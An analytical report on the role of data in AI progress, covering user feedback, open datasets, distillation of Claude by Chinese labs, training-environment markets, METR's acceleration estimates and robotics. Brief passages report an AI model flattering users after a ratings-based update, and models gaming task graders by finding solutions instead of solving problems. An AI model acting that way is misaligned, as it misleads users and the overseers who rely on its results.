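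### Do users' conversations improve models?

Conversations contain information that web pages usually lack. If a programmer asks an assistant to fix a bug and then replies that the program still crashes, the assistant's developer gets a realistic task and learns that the answer failed.

The clearest published evidence that such feedback helps comes from Cursor, a coding tool that suggests the next change to a program. In September 2025 its developers described training the suggestion model on whether programmers accepted or ignored its suggestions. By the company's own measurements, the new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before but saw fewer unwanted ones.

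Accepting a suggestion is an unusually clear signal, but feedback in ordinary chats is harder to use. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that training on what users said about earlier answers improved a model's responses to short test questions but not to longer, more complex ones.

User ratings can make a model worse. In April 2025, OpenAI added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company said the new reward had weakened the signal that limited flattery, and that other changes had probably contributed.

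Developers may not need hundreds of millions of users to get most of the benefit of user data. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI used tens of thousands of prompts, many of them from customers, and about 40 contractors wrote and ranked answers. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The prompts gave OpenAI realistic requests to train on, but paid workers judged the answers, and a competitor could also hire such workers.

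Anthropic's history also suggests that a large collection of user conversations wasn't essential to building a frontier model. Until it changed its consumer terms in August 2025, Anthropic did not train on ordinary chats by default, yet its models were already among the best at programming. Conversations could be more valuable now that people use AI agents for long tasks, but no leading developer has published a comparison of frontier models trained with and without them.

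### Models built on open data

Anyone can download enough text to train a capable model. FineWeb, a filtered collection of web pages that the AI company Hugging Face released in 2024, contains about 15 trillion tokens. Its text is free to download, but much of it is still under copyright. The Common Pile, an 8-terabyte collection from the nonprofit EleutherAI and its partners, contains only text that is in the public domain or under an open licence.

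Comma, a pair of 7-billion-parameter models trained on the Common Pile, did about as well as Meta's first two Llama models of the same size, which had trained on similar amounts of ordinary web text. Comma was relatively strong on knowledge and code, and weaker on everyday common sense, perhaps because few personal blogs and hobby sites have open licences. Alibaba's 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 was much better than Comma, but it had trained on 36 trillion tokens instead of at most 2 trillion, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from using only openly licensed text and how much from using less text and computing.

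Larger open projects get closer to commercial models. Swiss universities trained Apertus, which has 70 billion parameters. They excluded text from sites that had refused AI crawlers, including pages saved in older archives. Apertus was competitive in many languages but trailed the best open models in mathematics and code. Ai2 published the data behind Olmo 3 and reported that its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model came close to the Qwen 3 model of that size with about a sixth as many training tokens.

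These results show that a developer without a platform can build a good model, but not that open text alone is enough to build the best one. DeepSeek, which grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, comes closer to showing that open text is enough, with models trained largely on public web pages. Alibaba is a less clear example because it owns large shopping sites, although it attributes the growth of Qwen 3's dataset mainly to web pages, text extracted from PDF files and synthetic text from earlier Qwen models.

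The cost of computing is a more obvious obstacle. FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens are free to download, but training a 70-billion-parameter model on them once takes about 6.3 × 10^24 operations. If a rented chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, the run takes 4.4 million chip-hours and costs about $9 million. A run with a hundred times as much computing would cost nearly $900 million.

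### Distillation as a leak

A developer can also get some of the benefit of a rival's private data by distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. In the original technique from 2015, the new model learned to match the probabilities that the older one gave to every possible answer. Companies that sell access to their models don't reveal enough for this, as Nathan Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* Outsiders collect written answers instead. A developer might send a model 100,000 programming tasks, keep the solutions that pass tests, and train its own model to predict them.

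Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude in violation of its terms. It attributes more than 16 million exchanges to them, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the developers allegedly went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Anthropic says DeepSeek asked Claude in some prompts to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. It also says MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

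Anthropic said it had identified the three developers from internet addresses and other technical records. According to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, none of them had publicly responded by the time of publication.

Lambert guesses that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. The table applies that range to Anthropic's counts.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Approximate tokens |
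|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 billion to 3.8 billion |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 34 billion to 85 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 billion to 325 billion |

Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, compares these amounts with the 20 billion tokens of example answers used to fine-tune that model. By that measure, DeepSeek's campaign was too small to matter much, while the other two could have meaningfully improved the later stages of training. But Lambert doubts that distillation was crucial even in those two cases. Training on a stronger model's answers sometimes makes the new model worse, and large-scale reinforcement learning requires a model to learn from its own attempts, which takes a lot of computing power.

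The campaigns then grew. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026), Anthropic attributed 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek in 14 days of July, about 80 times the number in its February report. It linked another 151 million to Alibaba between May and July. Under Lambert's assumption, Alibaba's total would be 1.5 trillion to 3.8 trillion tokens. However, the length of these exchanges is unknown, and nobody has shown how many were used for training.

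American security agencies made similar accusations in September, which China's commerce ministry called "groundless and legally unsound". After an earlier accusation against Alibaba, Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, said that distillation was a common industry technique and that Anthropic was trying to hold China back. Chen and Zhang (2026) reported his remarks for the state-run Global Times in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. Tian is right that developers routinely distil their own models, but Anthropic's complaint is about copying a competitor's model without permission. Anthropic also has commercial and political interests in the dispute, because it competes with these companies and supports restrictions on selling them chips.

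Developers can reduce how much data others harvest from their models through distillation. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new measures had cut the amount harvested by about 90% to 99%. The measures restrict access to Claude's reasoning, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). The estimate can't include campaigns that Anthropic failed to detect.

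One of Anthropic's tests suggests why it protects Claude's reasoning. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that a model distilled from the full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. Hiding the details therefore made distillation less effective but not useless. Anthropic also said it had given up meaningful revenue by turning distillers away. Other developers may be less willing to do that, and distillers can switch to their models.

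Stan (2026) reports in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* that the company's founder, Zhang Yiming, barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result. If so, ByteDance, which owns TikTok, did not think its platform data could fully substitute for a rival's outputs.

### Data, computing, talent and money

AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on data from outside suppliers and tens of billions on computing, according to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. The real gap is smaller, because companies also use their own chips and staff to produce data. By some guesses, producing data takes about 20% of their computing. A company with enough money can therefore make or buy much of the data it lacks.

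Meta's experience shows that data and money together don't guarantee a leading model. It trained Llama 4 partly on public Facebook and Instagram posts, but the models disappointed many developers when they came out in April 2025. Two months later, Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a supplier of training data, and hired its chief executive to lead a new AI lab. It also offered some researchers pay packages reportedly worth more than $100 million. Meta evidently thought it lacked talent, and perhaps specialist data, despite having billions of users.

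Economists expect few companies to survive at the frontier, for reasons that go beyond data. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, point to economies of scale, because a developer can spread the high cost of training over every customer, and economies of scope, because the same model can, with minor changes, plan a holiday or check computer code. In their later paper, *Concentrating Intelligence*, they describe fierce competition among the leading developers but still see a risk that the market will become more concentrated.

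*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) gives data a larger role. In its mathematical model, the market tends towards a natural monopoly, in which one firm can outcompete all the others, when the ratio η/μ exceeds a certain threshold. Here η is the strength of the data feedback loop and μ is the rate at which data loses its value. The paper predicts that human feedback and synthetic data will push the industry past that threshold, and supports taxing data or forcing companies to share it.

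That prediction depends on η being high, and the published evidence on user conversations doesn't establish that it is. Distillation also weakens the mechanism, because rivals can learn from a leader's model without having its users. Synthetic data could still favour the leader, since the leader can generate training data with strong models it keeps private. But a company first needs computing power and skilled researchers to build those models.

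Competition authorities have mostly treated data as one concern among several. In July 2024, the European Commission, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the US Justice Department and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) jointly warned that a few companies could control the chips, computing power, data and expertise that AI developers need. In 2023, the CMA found that developers relied mostly on public data, but it thought private data might become more important. In 2024, it identified more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia.

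An FTC staff report in January 2025 examined the deals that tied OpenAI to Microsoft, and Anthropic to Amazon and Google. Its main concerns were access to computing and engineers, the difficulty of changing cloud provider, and the sensitive information that cloud companies could get from their partners. Through these deals, OpenAI and Anthropic made up for having no platform by getting money and computing from companies that had one.

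### Fields where data does decide

A developer of self-driving cars can't find its training data on the open web. In 2025, researchers at Waymo, Google's sister company, used 500,000 hours of driving data to train models that predict how traffic will move and plan a car's path. The models improved steadily with more computing power, following the same kind of scaling law as language models, and the best way to use extra computing power was to add driving data as well as make the models larger. The private dataset was nearly 900 times larger than Waymo's public dataset for the same kind of task, which contains about 570 hours.

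A university could not collect that much, but a rich company could. A thousand cars driving for ten hours a day would record 500,000 hours in 50 days, and at $50 an hour the drivers would cost $25 million. Collecting rare events, such as a child running into the road, would take much longer. More data also doesn't guarantee success. Tesla's customers had recorded far more driving than Waymo's fleet, yet Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in 2020, while Tesla didn't begin a small one, with safety monitors in the cars, until 2025.

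The owner's consent can matter more for a language with few speakers. In 2018, Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, asked its community to record themselves reading aloud and collected about 300 hours of labelled speech in ten days. It used them to build a speech recogniser that it says transcribes Māori with 92% accuracy. Te Hiku refused to sell the data to outside technology companies because it wanted Māori people to benefit from it. But its control was incomplete, because OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper learned some Māori from audio on the web.

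Industrial processes may be even harder for outsiders to learn. Only a chipmaker such as TSMC has detailed records of its production lines, and much of what its workers know isn't written down. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the policy organisation GovAI, told Transformer that even if every TSMC employee wore a camera and narrated the job, developers would need months of recordings just to begin. As with health records, a company that wants to build a specialised model needs the cooperation of whoever runs the process.

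### Whose goals AI serves

Even if many companies can build AI, the people affected by it may have no say in what it does. The Oxford economist Kasy (2026) argues in *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI* that who has a say matters more than how many companies can build AI. An AI system maximises some measurable objective, such as clicks on a social network, and people disagree about which objective it should be. Kasy argues that, in practice, whoever controls the data, computing, expertise and energy chooses the objective.

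Giving individuals rights over their own data wouldn't solve this problem. In one of Kasy's examples, people agree to share health records with an insurer because differential privacy hides who took part. The privacy protection works, but the insurer still learns to predict a disease from publicly available facts and refuses to cover anyone likely to get it, including people who never shared anything. Kasy therefore proposes collective control, for example through jury-like panels of randomly selected people who would help decide what such systems should aim for.

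The argument is strongest for systems like the insurer's, which depend on records about people and make decisions they can't easily avoid. It is weaker on the role of data in general chatbots. Kasy cites Grok, which produced antisemitic posts in 2025, as an example of an owner's values shaping a model. But xAI attributed that episode partly to a change in the chatbot's written instructions, which required control of the finished model but no new training data. When a developer releases a model for download and modification, others can also change its objective without access to the original data.

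## Is data the main limit on AI progress now?

The training sets that open developers describe grew by only about a quarter from 2025 to 2026, after years of more than doubling, yet AI models kept improving quickly. They improved most on tasks whose answers a program can check, because training on such tasks takes little human text. So a general shortage of data is probably not the main limit on AI progress now. Data is still a serious limit in fields where nobody has recorded how people do the work, or where it takes years to find out whether they did it well.

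### Checkable tasks and judgement

The best evidence on the pace of progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on an index of AI benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4.

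METR guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up in AI progress. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the speed-up. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

A company running out of useful data would be unlikely to double its pace, but outsiders can't tell how much new data Anthropic bought or generated over the same period. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks.

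METR's own tests suggest that progress has been slower on tasks that need judgement. METR rates a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, and its earlier results showed the length of task that leading models could complete doubling every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that models are weaker when a task needs judgement. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

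According to Newsroom America, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, but said that a fuller understanding would take much more work. Reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, but it is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as when a researcher chooses a new direction.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call this difference between checkable and open-ended work a "growing chasm". A lack of data could explain it, because few records show how a good researcher decides what to study. The lack of a quick and reliable check may matter just as much, because even a developer with thousands of examples of good research plans would struggle to tell which of a model's new plans was best.

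### Quantity, quality and coverage

Tom Davidson of Forethought divides data shortages into three types, an idea Davidson credits to the AI researcher Herbie Bradley:

| Type | What developers lack | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | More data of a kind they already have | More web pages, or more coding tasks of the same difficulty |
| Quality | Better demonstrations of skills the data already shows | An expert's step-by-step solution to a hard mathematics problem |
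| Coverage | Any data on a skill or field | A record of how a banker builds a financial model, when the existing data contains only finished ones |

When Sutskever said in 2024 that "we have but one internet", he was describing a limit on the quantity of data. Since then, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has made progress depend less on the quantity of human text. Epoch AI cites an estimate that DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model on tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems and answers, and that the model generated trillions of tokens while working through those problems.

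That method can't supply coverage by itself, because somebody first has to provide suitable tasks and a way to grade them. A model can practise a million programming problems without ever practising how to negotiate a lease. The argument in 2026 is therefore mostly about coverage. A lack of coverage is the shortage that closed data could most plausibly relieve, although many companies have never recorded the skills that developers want.

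### The market for tasks and demonstrations

Developers now pay people to create much of the data they lack. For example, experts record demonstrations, showing each step of a task for an AI model to imitate. OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models for this purpose, in a programme called Project Mercury.

Developers also buy training environments, in which a model can practise. An environment might include a copy of a spreadsheet program, hundreds of tasks and a program that grades the results. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI developers for an Epoch AI newsletter. They found that mathematics and coding came first, but that demand was growing for environments that simulate office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records.

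SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI and chips, reported that more than 35 companies had entered this market. Older data suppliers such as Mercor and Surge, which began by hiring people to label data or write answers, now sell environments too. AI developers also build their own, partly to keep their training priorities secret. Some software companies may help build environments based on their own products.

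Barber and Denain's interviewees and SemiAnalysis gave these prices:

| Purchase | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task with a grader | $200 to $2,000, and rarely as much as $20,000 |
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Contract with a supplier | Often six or seven figures per quarter |
| Exclusive rights | Four to five times the non-exclusive price |

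The price of exclusive rights is what one would expect if a supplier could otherwise sell the same task to four or five developers.

According to Forethought, Mercor's revenue was running at about $2 billion a year by mid-2026, and Surge's was reportedly around $1 billion. Davidson warns that these totals greatly overstate what AI developers spend on top experts, because they include the companies' profit margins, less skilled work and sales to other customers.

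Spending on computing is much larger than spending on data. In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and that this spending is growing fourfold a year. If that growth was steady, Anthropic spent about $26 billion over the four quarters to September 2026, and $1 billion would be about 4% of that. The comparison is rough, because the $1 billion was only discussed and excludes data made by Anthropic's own staff, while the $26 billion includes the cost of serving customers.

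The cost of data looks larger for an individual task. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes that a model makes 64 attempts at each task, using 500,000 tokens per attempt at $15 per million tokens. Computing then costs $480 per task for one training run, or $2,400 for five. Over five runs, a $200 task would account for 8% of the combined cost of data and computing, and a $2,000 task for 45%.

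Mechanize concludes that developers who buy cheap, poor tasks waste expensive computing. It sells training tasks, so it benefits if developers believe this. Its reasoning is still sound if the model learns little or nothing from a bad task. However, a developer's own computing may cost well under $15 per million tokens.

More money doesn't easily buy more good tasks. Barber and Denain's interviewees said the hardest part was keeping quality high as production grew. Suppliers have to check that their contractors aren't using a language model to do the work. They also have to test each grader repeatedly, because models find ways to score well without solving the problem. In some coding tasks, for example, a model could look up a later version of the program that already contained the solution.

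In some fields experts are scarce too. One is red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds environments for testing models' resistance to attack, told Transformer that there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire".

Tasks also lose value as models improve, even in fields that a developer's data already covers. Interviewees wanted tasks that a model solves at least once in 64 or 128 attempts, and one suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time.

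### Could a lack of data stop AI from improving itself?

Some researchers expect a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and then improve AI software faster and faster, even without more chips. In *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (Forethought, September 2026), Davidson argues that a lack of data would slow this process but not stop it. Davidson would be surprised if data limits more than doubled the time the process takes.

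Davidson accepts that data could significantly delay the start. AI models have plenty of computer code to learn from but much less data on research judgement, such as how to choose a promising experiment. If training on one kind of research task doesn't help much with others, developers may have to create data for most parts of the job.

Two other data shortages would appear once AI systems did most of the research. First, training data would lack coverage of new methods. Today's models understand the Transformer partly because people have written millions of tutorials, answers and programs about it, but none would exist for a method that an AI system had just invented. Second, quality would be harder to improve once models surpassed the best human experts, because developers could no longer copy better work from people.

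Davidson argues that data problems would slow every stage by a similar proportion, so each stage could still be faster than the last. Suppose AI would need four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, then one month to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything. If data problems made both stages 50% longer, the first would take six months and the second about six weeks.

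That conclusion depends on the delay shrinking along with the rest of the work. If each stage instead required six months of new measurements or recordings, the same two stages would take ten months and seven months. Later stages could not take less than six months, however good the AI researchers became. Davidson's assumption is more plausible for software experiments, which faster researchers can partly speed up, than for a drug trial.

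### Do learning methods transfer between fields?

Davidson expects the AI researchers to develop a learning method that needs no more examples than a person does. Sceptics object that a model trained on digital tasks often does badly at unfamiliar ones. Davidson replies that learning methods transfer well even though trained models transfer poorly. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but DeepMind's AlphaZero used the same method to learn both. Researchers developed the Transformer for text and later used it for images, sound and robot control.

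These examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because AlphaZero had as much data as it needed in every game. It learned chess by playing tens of millions of games against itself, and the rules determined the winner as soon as each game ended. Its success doesn't show that one method can learn many fields from very few examples. Davidson also uses the example of human beings, who can learn this way. The same brain can learn physics or medicine, neither of which existed when it evolved, but nobody knows how to reproduce human learning in a computer.

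The improvement would also have to be very large. Davidson estimates that a language model learns from 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime. Comparing tokens exaggerates the gap, because people also learn from sight, touch and conversation. Still, the largest data-efficiency gains in recent pretraining experiments were only about fivefold, and Davidson concedes that it is unclear how much the data efficiency of language-model training has improved over time. Davidson also considers other routes, such as models that learn during a task without changing their parameters.

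Tom Reed, a former GovAI researcher, made the opposing case in May, four months before Davidson's essay. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that AI gets good at what it can practise, and that for most jobs the data needed for practice doesn't exist. Making a model learn more from each example doesn't help when there are no examples. A programmer's finished work is text, but a negotiator leaves behind mostly descriptions of what happened. Reed notes that Claude can write convincing advice about the board game Dominion without being much good at playing it.

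Reed also doubts that AI systems could simulate the missing practice, because they couldn't tell whether their simulations were right. In one comparison Reed cites, human maintainers would have rejected almost half of the software fixes that automatic graders accepted. A simulated market has a further problem, since nobody knows how customers will respond to a new product until somebody offers it. Reed therefore expects AI to become broadly superhuman only after companies have used it throughout the economy and collected data on the results.

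In the Transformer interview, Reed applies a similar argument to AI research. Much of what researchers know about designing experiments or running huge computing clusters isn't written down, and some of it depends on studies that nobody has run. Recording experts at work would take months, and the first recordings might be the wrong kind. Reed thinks such delays could add several years.

The weakest step in Reed's case is from "no data exists" to "AI can't learn the job quickly". New employees usually have no complete record of the job either, and they learn by watching colleagues and making mistakes. Davidson calculates that if 1,000 people in a job recorded their work for four months, AI would have more than 300 years of experience to learn from. That would be enough for many jobs if AI learned as efficiently as people do, but not for decisions whose results take longer than four months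 to appear.

AI research may also be the field where Reed's argument applies least. AI developers employ the experts, can record their work, and own the computers that run their experiments. They can measure whether a new method lowers a model's loss, whereas a company may wait years to learn whether a merger was wise. The argument is stronger for the rest of the economy, where developers need the cooperation of other firms, many of which have reasons to refuse.

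### Patel's change of mind

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a popular podcast, was among the prominent sceptics. Transformer quotes his view that models would need "mind-stretching amounts of human expert trajectories" (step-by-step records of people doing tasks) in every field. If he is right, developers would have to repeat something like Project Mercury for thousands of occupations.

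On 13 November, Patel (2026) predicted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. The forecast changed mainly because of progress in mathematics, where AI struggled with school contests in 2024 but solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in 2026.

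Patel argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that models already do well. Developers mostly want methods that work in tests, even if no theory explains them, so a system could make progress by trying many combinations of known ideas. Patel also cites Anthropic's report that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work by August, up from under 1% in February.

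In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still said on 24 November that models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive at work. That criticism is compatible with Patel's current view if AI can automate AI research despite its present weaknesses and then help to fix them. Patel's view is now much closer to Davidson's, although this doesn't settle whether a better learning method would work in fields with little data.

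The comparison with mathematics also has a weakness. A computer can check a finished proof with little computing power, but a new training method may work in a small model and fail in a large one, and the only sure test is an expensive training run. If so, a shortage of computing power for these tests could limit AI research even if researchers always had new ideas.

### Robots

Robotics is the strongest evidence that AI still needs new data, because the web contains almost no records of the forces and joint movements a robot needs. In a 2025 article in *Science Robotics*, the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg calls the difference between the data available for robots and for large language models a "100,000-year data gap", because a person would need about that long to read the text used to train a language model. Fifteen trillion tokens are about 12 trillion words, which would take about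 95,000 years to read at 240 words a minute without a break.

The start-up Generalist AI said in November 2025 that it had trained a robot model on 270,000 hours, or about 31 years, of recorded physical tasks. A dataset of 100,000 years would be roughly 3,000 times as large. The company was adding 10,000 hours a week, and at that rate it would need about 1,700 years to collect that much.

An hour of reading and an hour of handling objects don't teach the same amount, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger. Robots may also need less data than language models, which learn about nearly every subject people write about.

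The variety of the data can matter more than the number of hours. In 2025 Physical Intelligence trained a robot model called π0.5 to tidy kitchens and bedrooms. The training data included only about 400 hours from mobile robots in homes, along with data from other robots and the web. After training on data from about 100 homes, the model did nearly as well in an unfamiliar home as a model trained on data from that home. It still made mistakes, and tidying a bedroom is much simpler than repairing a boiler.

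Video of people at work is easier to collect than robot data. *EgoScale* (2026), from a team led by Nvidia researchers, describes training a model for robot hands on more than 20,000 hours of first-person video with records of people's hand movements. The model's prediction error kept falling as the amount of video grew, and the training also helped real robots succeed at tasks. But the model also needed some robot data, because video doesn't record how hard a person grips.

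Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to make robots reliable enough to sell, then collecting data as they work. Goldberg co-founded a company that sells parcel-sorting robots built on this principle. The method works best for jobs where a robot is already useful, so it may leave gaps in the data for other jobs.

Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that the AI researcher Ege Erdil expects slow progress overall, with a median date of 2040 for full automation, but still expects robots to do simple tasks such as folding laundry at roughly human speed by 2027. Laundry is a good task for collecting data, since a robot can practise it thousands of times and a torn shirt costs little. Many other physical jobs, such as surgery, allow far fewer mistakes.

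### Power, chips and money

In August 2024 Epoch AI estimated how large a training run each of four limits would allow by 2030, in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*:

| Limit | Largest possible training run, in operations |
|---|---|
| Electric power, spread across US sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Production of AI chips | 1 × 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Unavoidable delays in computation | 3 × 10^30 to 1 × 10^32 |

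Epoch AI concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be possible by 2030, with power likely to become the limit first and chips second. But its estimate for data has the widest range. The low end for data is only 6 × 10^28 operations, which is below the low end for chips.

The ranking also depends on substitutes for text. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations needs about 820 trillion tokens, nearly three times the 300 trillion that Villalobos and colleagues consider usable, even when repeated data is counted. Epoch AI reached a higher total by including images, video and sound, and synthetic data could add more. If none of these substitutes worked well, data could become the limit before power or chips did.

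In its later report for Google DeepMind, *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI still expects computing to limit general-purpose language models more than data does, partly because developers can use computing to generate data for training models to reason. The report projects that the largest models of 2030 will use about 1,000 times as much training compute as those of 2025. The chips and other equipment for one such model would cost around $200 billion, and running them would take about 10 gigawatts, which only the largest power plants can supply.

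The report describes investment as a key uncertainty, because companies will pay for such projects only if they expect to earn the money back. So far they have been willing to pay. Anthropic's spending on computing, for example, rose from $433 million in 2023 to a rate of nearly $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026.

These comparisons are mostly about whether developers will have enough tokens to make use of their chips. A developer could have enough tokens and still have no data on how to run a chip factory. Epoch AI expects specialist data to become more valuable for this reason. It considers such data most important where models can't learn the skill from other sources and where collecting the data takes special knowledge or equipment.
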